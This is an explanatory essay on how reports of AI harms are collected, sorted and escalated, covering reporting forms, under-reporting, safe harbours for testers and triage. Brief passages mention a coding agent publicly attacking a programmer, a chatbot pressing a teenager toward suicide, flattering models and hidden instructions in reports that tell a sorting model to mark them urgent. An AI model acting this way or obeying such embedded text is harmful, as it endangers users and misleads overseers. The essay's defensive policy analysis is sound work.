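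Both users should also write to the company, which can fix the fault. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a way to contact them, so the Californian should at least be able to find an address if the chatbot runs on a recent model. In Europe, a complaint can also make a developer aware of a serious incident that Article 55 then requires it to report. A near miss probably wouldn't trigger that duty, but a report that someone had taken the dose and ended up in intensive care might. The developer would then have to report the incident to the AI Office, where the patient had no direct way to raise it.

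## Deciding what a report must contain

The office that receives a report often has to work out what happened from the completed form alone. What the form should include depends on what the office hopes to find, and Dai and colleagues give four examples. Officials who monitor vaccines look for unusually common reactions, so they need to know the vaccine, the reaction and a few facts about the patient. A charity investigating a bank's loan algorithm needs applicants' demographic details to see whether one group fares worse than others. A hospital checking software that writes up appointments would collect the software's draft, the doctor's edits and any comments. If OpenAI ran such a scheme for ChatGPT, it would collect the transcript and the user's own notes.

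The doctor's edits are particularly useful because they can reveal a fault that nobody would have called a harm. A doctor who corrects a prescription has prevented an injury and probably sees nothing to complain about. If the hospital compares hundreds of these corrections, it may find that the software often makes mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. A form with space only for injuries would miss that evidence.

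### What each item makes possible

The system's name, its version and the time of the event make it possible to identify the model involved. The time matters because a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 lasted only about a week, so a complaint about "ChatGPT last spring" could concern that model or the ones before and after it. An engineer can usually tell which from the date and hour. People using an app built on another company's model often don't know which model it is, so it is better to ask them for the app's name and web address than to make them guess.

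The transcript and settings let an investigator reproduce the event. Relevant settings include the language, the user's standing instructions, if any, and whether the chatbot has a memory that carries facts from old conversations into new ones. Even then, one attempt proves little, because chatbots' answers are partly random. If a bad answer appears with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 2%, for example, ten attempts would produce the bad answer only 18% of the time, so an office that closed the file after ten attempts would usually be dismissing a valid complaint. An investigator would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the bad answer.

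Staff need an account of the harm to judge its severity. It should cover what happened, when, and any loss of money, health or time. It should also cover what could have happened, since a near miss may deserve more attention than a minor injury.

Facts about the affected person let analysts compare groups. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical skin-cancer scanner that often mistakes harmless moles on pale skin for malignant ones. Each patient experiences a single false alarm, and analysts could see the pattern only if the reports recorded skin tone. The useful facts vary with the product, so a form for a skin scanner should include skin tone, and a form for a chatbot might include the user's first language.

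Contact details allow staff to ask for whatever is missing. Some of it, however, the reporter never had.

| Purpose | What the user can supply | What only the company holds |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | App name, model name on the screen, date and time | Exact version, and any trial that included this user |
| Reproduction | Transcript, attached files, visible settings | Hidden instructions and full logs |
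| Judging severity | What happened and what it cost | Similar complaints from its other users |
| Comparing groups | Relevant facts about themselves | Records of users who never complained |
| Follow-up | Email address or phone number | Account details |
| Calculating a rate | How often they used the system | Exposure |

Hidden instructions are text that the company running an app adds to each conversation without showing it to the user. They can change an answer completely, and that company may have written them rather than the model's developer. A user can't include them in a report, but giving the exact time or the conversation's ID number helps the company's staff find the right log.

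Some outsiders have a legal right to information that users can't see. The EU's AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the European Commission demand documents from makers of general-purpose models and request access to the models, including source code. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects them. A rejected loan applicant could use it to find out what part the AI played and put the answer in a report. But the applicant has to think to ask, and the right will probably be of little use until the rules for those systems apply in December 2027.

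### What the official forms include

California's SB 53 requires its reporting form to cover four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

The OECD's framework is much longer. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible items from four existing schemes and kept 29, of which only seven are compulsory. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the schemes, and the other 19 filled gaps.

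The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form meant mainly for companies that supply high-risk AI systems.

| | SB 53 | OECD framework | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| System name and version | Not listed | Optional | Included |
| Date | Required | Optional; first known occurrence | Start and end dates |
| Transcript | Not listed | Supporting material required, but of any kind | No separate field |
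| Steps to reproduce | Not listed | Optional | No separate field |
| Harm | Reasons the incident qualifies | Severity and type required | Eight categories and a description |
| Facts about those affected | Not listed | Optional broad groups, such as children or workers | Estimated number of users |
| Contact details | Not listed | Required | Included |
| Exposure | Not listed | Optional; four broad bands | Not included |

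A developer could supply all four of California's items without naming the model. The state can add fields to its form, and a developer would probably name the model anyway as a matter of routine, but a member of the public has no such routine. The question about internal use is valuable because the public never sees a model that a company uses only internally.

The OECD's compulsory items are an odd choice for tracing faults. A valid report can omit the system, its version and the date, but it must state how the AI was related to the incident, with options such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", and most users have no way of knowing this. The choice makes more sense for the OECD's incident monitor, where it plans to use the framework, because the monitor has relied on news stories and journalists rarely know a version number. Perset and colleagues expect other organisations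 to adapt the list, including by making more items compulsory.

The Commission's draft is the best of the three for attribution and follow-up. It has fields for the software version and the contact details of the person who first reported the problem, and companies can file an initial report and update it as they learn more. Its fields for serial and batch numbers suit physical products better than chatbots. Companies need not attach logs, and they report how many people were affected but not how many used the system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) names early warning of harmful patterns as the first aim of these reports, but an authority can't turn the reports into rates without knowing how many people used the system. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the Commission published a separate template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy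 Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

Members of the public get less guidance. Under the AI Act, a company that builds on someone else's model and complains about the model's maker must at least describe the facts, cite the provisions concerned and explain why it thinks the maker broke them. Anyone else complaining to a national authority needs only grounds to suspect an infringement. That makes it easy to complain, but people with no list to follow are likely to leave out the version, the time and the transcript.

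Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, argue that the contents they propose for compulsory reports should also inform voluntary reports and those from citizens. Shared fields would make it easier to combine reports from different channels. But the required fields should differ by channel, because a company can look up its software version and a user often can't.

Researchers who find a flaw by testing a system may have no victim to describe, so the main part of their report is the steps to reproduce the flaw. A 2025 proposal by Longpre and colleagues includes a sample workflow for reporting flaws, and Dai and colleagues would reuse much of it in a reporting scheme for the public.

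### What missing fields cost

The best evidence on incomplete reports comes from MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device problems. Babic and colleagues matched 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023 to 823 devices that use AI, then checked how often four fields in the reports were blank or marked "no information".

The location of the event was missing from every report, compared with 90.1% of reports on devices in general. The date was missing from 32% (21.9% for devices in general) and the reporter's occupation from 30% (12.7%). According to the study, 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general, but the study's own counts come to 65%. An analyst who needed both the date and the occupation could use between 38% and 68% of the reports, depending on how many were missing both.

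These gaps are especially damaging for AI, because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients. Without a location, nobody can check for that. It is less clear that AI itself makes reports worse. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-sugar monitor sold directly to consumers, account for 594 of the 943 reports. The higher figures may largely reflect how those two manufacturers fill in forms.

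Following up later often fails. The maker of the blood-sugar monitor recorded that one user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff and that another had not replied to several messages.

An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), measured the effect of missing information more directly. It examined 429 reports about devices that use AI and found that 108 were potentially related to the AI, while 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. AI might therefore have played a part in anywhere from 25% to 60% of the cases, a range too wide to be much use to a regulator.

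Completed fields can mislead too. MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Babic and colleagues found two deaths, both of people using the blood-sugar monitor, but neither report suggested that the device was responsible. One report listed as an injury concerned a heart patient who had received a false all-clear, which the company traced to a human analyst. Two reports about a remote patient-monitoring system described emergency alerts that never reached the staff. Nobody was badly hurt, so these were classed as malfunctions, along with 91% of the other reports. Anyone who started with the most serious category would have read about the two deaths first and might never have reached the failed alerts.

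Sometimes investigators can't find the reports. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 medical-device databases worldwide and found that most did not label devices that use AI, so they had to start with products they already knew and search for similar ones. Product names also vary between countries and change over time, which made it hard to match evidence about an old version to the one on sale.

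Better forms would not solve every problem in MAUDE. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single patient's diagnosis can show that the prediction was wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. To detect the fault, someone must record the predictions and diagnoses for all 100 patients, including those with no complaint. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send regulators quarterly updates on changes in their training data, in where hospitals use the device and in its performance. These updates could reveal harms that complaint forms can't, if manufacturers look for them and report them honestly.

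### Free text or categories, short or long

Categories make reports easy to count. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used standard codes to sort MAUDE reports into 27 types of problem, which would have taken far longer if every report were only a written description. But one of the 27 types covers all software, whether or not it uses AI, so the codes don't distinguish a bad prediction from a frozen screen. Categories reflect the problems their designers expected, and an unfamiliar harm tends to be filed under "other".

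Free text can describe something new, and the written accounts exposed the misfiled deaths. But free text is harder to analyse. Ong and colleagues tried to process device reports automatically and gave up because the results weren't accurate enough. Language models have since made this work much easier, but they can't recover a version number that was left out of the report.

A sensible form begins with an open question about what happened, followed by a few fixed questions. The reporter should describe the outcome, and trained staff should assign the cause later. Outcome and cause need separate fields so that a death during use of a product doesn't automatically count as a death caused by it.

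A longer form produces better reports but fewer of them. Suppose 1,000 people would complete a short form and 30% of their reports would be good enough to investigate, while 400 would complete a long one and 70% of theirs would be. The short form yields 300 usable reports and the long one 280. But the long form would also miss the experiences of the 600 people who gave up, who may differ from those who finished, for instance because they were more distressed or read the language less well.

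One way to shorten the form without losing much is to ask first for the information that disappears soonest. Companies update models, users delete conversations, and people forget which settings they had on. The first page should therefore ask for the date, product, transcript, settings and a contact address. Questions about age or occupation can wait for a follow-up message, though some people will never answer it.

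### Links, screenshots and private conversations

Many chatbots let users create a link to a copy of a conversation. A link usually preserves much more of the exchange than a screenshot, and it is harder to fake because the company hosts the page. But the user or the company can delete the link, and anyone who obtains it may be able to read the whole conversation. The copy may also leave out uploaded files or anything the chatbot remembered from earlier sessions.

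A screenshot of a conversation can still be read after the company removes the linked page, and it can capture details that the link omits, such as the model name or an on-screen warning. But screenshots are easy to crop or edit. A user might show a chatbot recommending something dangerous and leave out the earlier request to play a villain in a story. The best evidence is a full export or a link, along with a screenshot of the settings. Staff should save their own copy of a linked conversation as soon as the report arrives.

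Full transcripts create a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and relatives. Removing personal details protects users but can destroy the evidence. If a chatbot gives worse career advice to users with Arabic names, an investigator who repeats the conversation with "Person A" in place of "Fatima" may not see the fault. Using another Arabic name instead would usually protect the user and preserve the effect. The office could keep the original for a few authorised investigators and give everyone else the altered copy.

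The form should ask separately for permission to analyse the conversation, to pass it to the company and to publish it, because someone who agrees to analysis may have good reason to refuse the others. A person who won't share the transcript can still give the time and the conversation's identification number so the company can find the log, but an outside investigator then has to trust the company's account of what was in it.

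### Harms that build up over weeks

A single exchange is poor evidence of a gradual harm. If someone comes to depend on a chatbot over three months, any one conversation may look kind and sensible. The user is likely to report the most dramatic one, which may not be typical.

The OECD's definition of an incident includes a "series of events", but its form has space only for the date of the first known occurrence. The Commission's form has fields for start and end dates, which are better suited to gradual harm. Neither form has a field for how often the person used the system or how their use changed.

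An export of the whole history can fill that gap, because an analyst can use its timestamps to count the conversations in each week instead of relying on the user's memory. If there is too much to read, staff can read the first conversation from each week and compare this sample with the conversations the user selected. They should keep the two sets separate, since only the weekly sample gives a fair picture of how the chatbot usually behaved.

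Relatives may notice a change before the user does, so a form for gradual harms should have room for a second person's account. Dai and colleagues include users' loved ones among the people who could report on ChatGPT. A sister might write that her brother stopped seeing friends in May, which he wouldn't think to mention. A full history and two accounts can show whether the chatbot's behaviour changed before the person did, though not what would have happened without the chatbot.

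### Rewriting a vague complaint

Consider an invented complaint about an invented chatbot called Marlo:

> Your chatbot told me my business idea was brilliant and now I've lost thousands. Somebody should do something about this.

The office can't tell which product is involved, what the chatbot actually wrote or whether it had anything to do with the loss. After a few questions, the same person might send this:

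> I used Marlo's free Android app most evenings from 3 March to 10 April 2026 to ask about opening a candle shop. The screen showed "Marlo 3". Memory was on and I hadn't written any instructions of my own. On 3 March the app gave me a list of risks. From about 20 March it stopped mentioning them, and on 9 April it said my sales forecast was realistic and I should sign the lease. I signed the next day, then pulled out and lost a £4,000 deposit. A friend who is an accountant says the forecast left out the rent. I've attached all 31 conversations and marked the four that matter most. I'm 58 and have never run a business. You can email me, and you can show the conversations to the company, but please don't publish them.

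The product, model name and dates give investigators a system to examine and a period in which to look for changes. The amount lost lets them judge severity. The accountant's comment identifies an error in the chatbot's advice, which the loss alone would not show because a shop can fail after good advice.

The age and lack of experience would let analysts check whether beginners receive more flattery than people who have run a business. The email address lets staff ask for the forecast if it is missing from the export, and the permission lets them send the conversations to Marlo's developer.

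With the full history, an investigator can test two explanations for the change around 20 March. They can ask Marlo 3 the original question in a new conversation with memory off, then ask it again with the earlier conversations included. If only the second answer leaves out the risks, the chatbot may be adapting to a user who keeps sounding enthusiastic. If both answers leave them out, the developer may have changed the model for everyone, and dated transcripts from other users could help confirm this.

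The complainant noticed the lost deposit, but might not have noticed that the warnings had stopped without rereading the conversations to fill in the form. Marlo's developer would still have to disclose whether it updated the model that week, what hidden instructions the app contained, and how many other people had asked the app about their business plans.

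## Getting people to report and sorting what arrives

Marlo's user complained, but most people who come to harm never do. The best figures on under-reporting come from drug safety. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) covers 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the harmful drug reactions that researchers found through intensive searching with those reported to an official system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%.

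Doctors often fail to report even the worst reactions. In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that destroys the skin. Of 674 cases over six years, 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. One Australian centre had reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so rates as low as Canada's aren't inevitable.

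If 94% of harms go unreported, the report-to-incidence ratio is about 0.06. The ratio is probably lower for AI, because the cause of a harm is harder to trace. The 94% also excludes reactions that the researchers failed to find.

Surveys of health workers suggest why some adverse drug reactions go unreported. Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction. In a survey described in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 38% of 132 respondents said they had not always reported the reactions they suspected. Of the 55 who had never filed a report, 43 said they would have done so if they had noticed a reaction, though some had probably seen reactions without recognising them. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated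 with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that their earlier review strongly linked under-reporting to professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Training might improve both.

### Who reports sooner

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, analysed 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made to the city's parks department. They used repeat reports of the same problem to estimate how long residents take to report one. Residents took about 2.2 days to first report a hazardous tree in poor condition in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For less visible problems with roots, sewers and pavements, they took 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Residents of some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as residents of others, and reporting was generally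 faster in neighbourhoods that were richer, whiter, more educated and more densely populated.

These differences affected who got help, because the department gave priority to problems that residents had reported earlier or more often. The most dangerous problems typically lasted 2 days from start to repair in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens, though slower inspections and repairs also contributed to the gap. An AI office that took up the most-reported problems first would similarly favour confident users with time to write.

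The gap may be harder to measure for AI because a chatbot conversation usually has only one witness, while anyone walking past can report a leaning tree. Liu and colleagues say their method works mainly for public problems that several people can report independently. They also found that some of the social patterns in Chicago differed from those in New York, so an AI office couldn't simply use New York's figures to correct its own.

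### Making it easier and safer to report

To report a problem, people first have to find out where to send the report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers who look for such flaws did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms, and some developers have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. If specialists have trouble finding the right place, most ordinary users will too. A button beside each answer helps people who notice a problem immediately, and it can attach the transcript automatically. Someone who loses a deposit because of an answer they got six weeks earlier needs a contact address that is still easy to find.

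The forms also differ in how many fields people must fill in. One of OpenAI's forms has four compulsory fields, while the one from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has 18 to 20. Longpre and colleagues built their own system, also called FLARE-AI, with six compulsory fields and up to 30 in total, and it shows people only the questions that apply to their case. Only three of the 12 existing systems let people report anonymously.

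People are probably more likely to report again if they get a reply, especially one that tells them what changed because of their report. The evidence that all these measures work is weaker than the evidence that people under-report. FLARE-AI's designers improved it after watching security researchers use it, but they haven't yet measured whether it increases the number of reports.

Some people who could report a problem need protection from punishment more than they need an easy way to report. In aviation's near-miss reporting system, the regulator gives up some chances to punish pilots and in return learns about dangers that nobody else saw. People who test AI systems need similar protection, because the proof of a flaw is often a transcript of the tester breaking the company's rules.

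### A safe harbour for testers

Testers can find harms that ordinary users never notice, so rules that deter testers make these harms especially hard to find. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers, whose terms of service prohibited much of what testers do, such as getting a chatbot past its safeguards. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work, without giving a warning or reason. The researchers' colleagues also said they were tempted to study milder problems, which were less likely to get their accounts suspended. These reports came from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety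 research, so they leave out anyone the rules had deterred entirely.

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. It would cover claims under the main American anti-hacking law and the copyright rules against bypassing technical locks. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, which Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed. A company's promise can't prevent criminal charges, however, and in some places generating certain kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose.

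The second promise, a technical safe harbour, is that the developer will not suspend testers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and give them access that the developer can trace to the institution. Alternatively, the developer could suspend accounts as it does now but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers.

Companies now offer some of this protection. OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same researchers, still concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has since published standard terms for its customers. Customers that adopt them promise to take no legal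 action over good-faith AI research, exempt it from some of their terms of service and support researchers if someone else pursues a claim. The terms cover only systems that the customer owns or controls, so someone testing a clinic's chatbot might have the clinic's permission but not the model developer's.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment for *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. They would probably object that a request for help with a weapon looks the same whether it comes from a tester or a terrorist, and Longpre and colleagues accept that telling them apart is the main difficulty. They propose judging people by what they do afterwards, so that an attacker who never reports the flaw gets no protection. This works well for lawsuits, which always come later, but less well for suspensions, because a company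 that waits to see what someone does with dangerous instructions may act too late. Advance approval reduces that risk but leaves out ordinary users who stumble on a flaw and repeat it to make sure.

Developers also want a say in when flaws become public. In a policy quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate the timing so that disclosure doesn't harm customers. This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to defend if the chatbot is already misleading users, who could protect themselves if they knew. Companies may also worry about lawsuits, though they are less likely to say so. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

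### Triage, step by step

When a report arrives, staff should acknowledge it, give the sender a reference number and ask for any missing information. They should also check immediately whether anyone is in danger. Sexual images of children need separate treatment from the start, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime. FLARE-AI's first set of questions covers such material, and if the reporter answers yes, the system sends them to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. Few existing systems give guidance on this.

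Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports differing only slightly in their prompts or outputs could flood the system, and suggested software that compares meaning instead of exact wording. Staff should link duplicates but keep every report. If fifty people report the same failure, one investigation may be enough, but the count is evidence of how far the problem has spread. Staff should also be careful about treating similar reports as duplicates, since two users who received different wrong doses for the same medicine may have found two separate faults.

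Staff judge a report's credibility by whether the event probably happened as described. A working link to the conversation is good evidence, and so is the name of a model that was available on the date given. Staff can mark a report "unconfirmed" and keep it, because a later report may support it. They consider separately whether AI caused the harm, which is also a separate question on the form.

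Staff should rate the severity of potential and actual harm separately. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that flattery or subtle misinformation can look minor for one person but be severe across a population, and FLARE-AI now has separate questions about individual and population severity. Severity also depends on who is harmed. Gomez and colleagues note that a chatbot that reinforces delusions poses a different risk to someone who already has psychosis, yet existing severity scales don't adjust for this.

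Staff then try to reproduce the event, which can take many attempts if the fault is rare. An investigator outside the company may break its terms of service by repeating a dangerous prompt, so a reporting office needs a safe harbour as much as an academic does. If the danger is serious, a warning should go out before anyone has reproduced the event.

Routing means sending a report to whoever can act on it, which may be several organisations. The same flaw can affect models from different developers, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. FLARE-AI lets people send one report to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies at once. But attackers can also use a description of an unrepaired flaw, and each extra recipient could leak it. Staff therefore need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, but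 only two of the 12 systems include a question about this.

### Which cases go higher

The last step is escalation, which means passing a case to someone with more authority or resources. The eight criteria for an international response that Gomez and colleagues tried on ten incidents ask, in order:

1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
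3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems share?

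If the answer to the third question is yes, the case is escalated even if nobody has been hurt. Other cases can be escalated if they involve severe harm that crosses borders.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage using AI; Grok's sexualised fake images; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; propaganda planted in AI training data |
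| Alert other countries | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a violent user |

"Discard" means only that a case needs no international response. An office that collects reports should still keep the last case, because it may show that a company's warning process failed. According to the allegation, OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations of someone who later carried out a school shooting, and the company told nobody. The case meets the criteria for discarding because AI did not cause the attack.

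Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four design patterns in current rules. Many rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, as SB 53 does when someone steals a model's weights. But a developer may see its model help someone work on a weapon and never learn what the person did next. The World Health Organization's rules are stricter and require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

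Rules also tend to treat each incident separately, so a reviewer could miss the scale of the Grok images. European financial regulation avoids this by requiring firms to assess computer failures with the same root cause together.

Other rules set thresholds that nobody can test in practice. The EU's AI Act counts a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident. To apply this threshold, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation and work out what a breach of each would look like in its own data. SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage are clear enough, but they exclude a security breach that affects 10,000 people and causes some of them psychological harm. The financial rules fall between these two, with measurable limits such as 100,000 affected clients or a failure lasting more than 24 hours.

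The fourth pattern is to look for a single event when the harm is continuous. If emotional dependence on chatbots is always present in many countries, a rule for raising alerts will trigger either constantly or never. Banks have a similar problem with fraud, so they expect a certain amount and escalate when losses exceed a set level. Gomez and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI, with an alert when the share of affected users rises abnormally. Developers would first have to agree on definitions and measure continuously. So far they have published only occasional snapshots.

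The four patterns are convincing because the legal texts support them. It is less certain that the eight criteria work, since the researchers tested their own design on cases they had picked. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category of harm. Each scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to add these up. Both cases escalated only when the researchers assessed many incidents together, and their judgement probably played a part. All ten incidents were already public, so the test can't show how the criteria would handle a harm that nobody had noticed.

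### The South Korean backlog

The Korea Communications Standards Commission received 119 complaints about AI chatbot sites over more than three years and had not finished reviewing 76 of them, according to the newspaper Korea JoongAng Daily. Forty-three reviews had taken more than 180 days, and one case had been open for 494 days. Of the 119 complaints, 111 concerned content harmful to minors, including 23 about content intended to exploit them sexually. The newspaper also describes a conversation on Zeta, an app popular with teenagers, in which the chatbot pressed a user to commit suicide while the safety mode for minors was on.

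The commission blamed a shortage of staff, but written criteria for judging chatbot complaints would probably help more than a second employee. One employee handles all complaints about content harmful to minors, and staff change jobs every two years. Still, 119 complaints in three years is about three a month, which one person could surely read. The employee had no guidelines for judging chatbot complaints and little law to apply. South Korea's Youth Protection Act restricts fixed works such as films, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for one user.

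A member of parliament, Kim Sun-min, wants time limits for reviews. The limits would stop complaints from sitting for a year, but limits without criteria might only produce faster rejections.

The small number of complaints is as worrying as the delay. Zeta accounted for 17 of them, though it had 1.54 million monthly users by the latest count. A commission that relied on these complaints would learn almost nothing about how often the app harms teenagers.

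### Complaints written by AI

British public bodies, by contrast, are getting too much material. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* relays a *Guardian* report in which a caseworker for a member of parliament said that half the emails her office receives involve AI. One complaint to a public body ran to about 200 pages. Most of these complaints are not about AI systems, but an office that collects reports of AI harm should also expect many long submissions, since its users all have access to chatbots.

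According to a legal guide in the National Law Review, complaints written with AI tend to repeat one concern in several ways and cite irrelevant or nonexistent laws, yet often leave out what happened and when. Some go to the wrong organisation because the AI misidentified who was responsible. The guide advises handling these complaints like any others and says that asking whether someone used AI rarely helps.

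Writing a formal complaint used to take effort, which discouraged frivolous complaints but also people with little time or schooling. AI could make complaining easier for the groups that report least. But a polished letter no longer shows that the complainant was careful, so staff have to rely more on the attached evidence. A chatbot may also have added details that the sender didn't check, and the best way to find out is to compare the letter with the original transcript.

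Some public bodies are considering word limits or forms with fixed questions. A limit on the description makes sense for AI harms, as long as it doesn't apply to attachments, which may contain the only evidence of a gradual harm.

### Organised false reports

Some false reports may be deliberate. A company might file them to get a regulator to investigate a rival, or users might file them to try to force a developer to bring back an older model they preferred. If a portal also invites reports of good experiences, a developer's supporters could bury the complaints in praise.

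Coordinated false reports used to be recognizable by their identical wording, but a language model can now write the same complaint in 500 different ways. A sudden burst of reports doesn't prove a campaign either, since a newspaper article can prompt hundreds of real victims to write on the same day. Conversation links and identification numbers that the developer can check against its logs are more useful. The developer may benefit from calling a report false, so the office should ask for the logged conversation, not just whether the report is true. It should also read the whole exchange, because campaigners can coax a real chatbot into giving the bad answer they report.

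Anonymity makes manipulation easier because one person can file many reports under different guises. Confidential reporting lets the office count people instead of reports, since it knows who filed each one. An anonymous report can still justify an investigation if it includes a good transcript. Staff shouldn't count a hundred anonymous reports without evidence as a hundred victims, but if they throw out the whole batch, they may discard genuine complaints.

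### What software can sort

Software can group similar reports, translate them, spot missing information and suggest where to send them. Some British councils already use AI to summarise information and draft emails. Software can also greatly speed up sorting. Suppose, for illustration, that an office receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 are serious. If its software flags 90 of the serious reports and 495 of the others, staff have 585 to read instead of 10,000, and about 15% of those are serious instead of 1%.

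The other ten serious reports are among the 9,415 that nobody reads. If the software learned from past reports, these ten are likely to be unlike the ones it learned from. They might all describe the same new harm, and the system would then miss that harm completely despite catching 90% of serious reports. Summarizing a single report can also hide a new harm, by leaving out the odd detail that an investigator would have noticed.

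Using language models to sort reports brings further risks. Someone can hide instructions in a report that tell the model to mark it urgent. If a developer uses its own chatbot to sort complaints about that chatbot, the sorter may have the same fault that users are reporting. For example, a model that flatters users may fail to flag flattery in a transcript.

Staff should therefore read a random sample of what the software rejects. In the example, a sample of 500 has only a 42% chance of including at least one of the ten missed reports. If the same numbers came in every month, five monthly samples would raise that chance to 93%.

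## Turning many reports into a warning

Suppose an office sorts its reports and finds 30 from people who became severely depressed while using a particular chatbot. The staff can't tell from the number alone whether the chatbot is doing harm. Drug companies have the same difficulty. A book from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, gives the example of 30 reports of strokes among people taking a drug. Nobody can say whether 30 is too many unless they know how many people took the drug and how many strokes to expect among them without it.

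The background rate is how often a harm happens to similar people who don't use the product. Combined with exposure, it gives the number of cases to expect by coincidence:

cases expected by coincidence = people exposed × background rate × length of time

Suppose 2 million people use the chatbot, and 0.5% of similar people become severely depressed in any given month. About 10,000 users a month will then become severely depressed even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. If 0.3% of them blame the chatbot and write in, the office will receive 30 reports a month. But even five reports from users who believe the chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission would justify an investigation, because hardly anyone develops that belief by coincidence.

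### A vaccine injury that reports caught

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of illness after vaccination in the United States. The FDA runs it with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Vaccine makers must pass on any report they receive, and doctors, patients and families can also submit reports.

In 1999 VAERS helped expose a danger in RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in babies. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* describes 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The reports arrived during the vaccine's first ten months on the market. Eight of the babies needed surgery, and all 15 recovered.

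The CDC estimated how many babies would have developed intussusception within a week of a dose by coincidence. Before the vaccine went on sale, hospitals in New York admitted 51 babies per 100,000 with the condition each year. Doctors had since given about 1.5 million doses, and counting one week after each dose gives a total of roughly 29,000 years of babies' lives. At the New York rate, about 15 babies would fall ill in that time even if the vaccine had no effect. Reports showed 11 babies who became ill within a week of a dose, so the vaccine looked harmless by this comparison.

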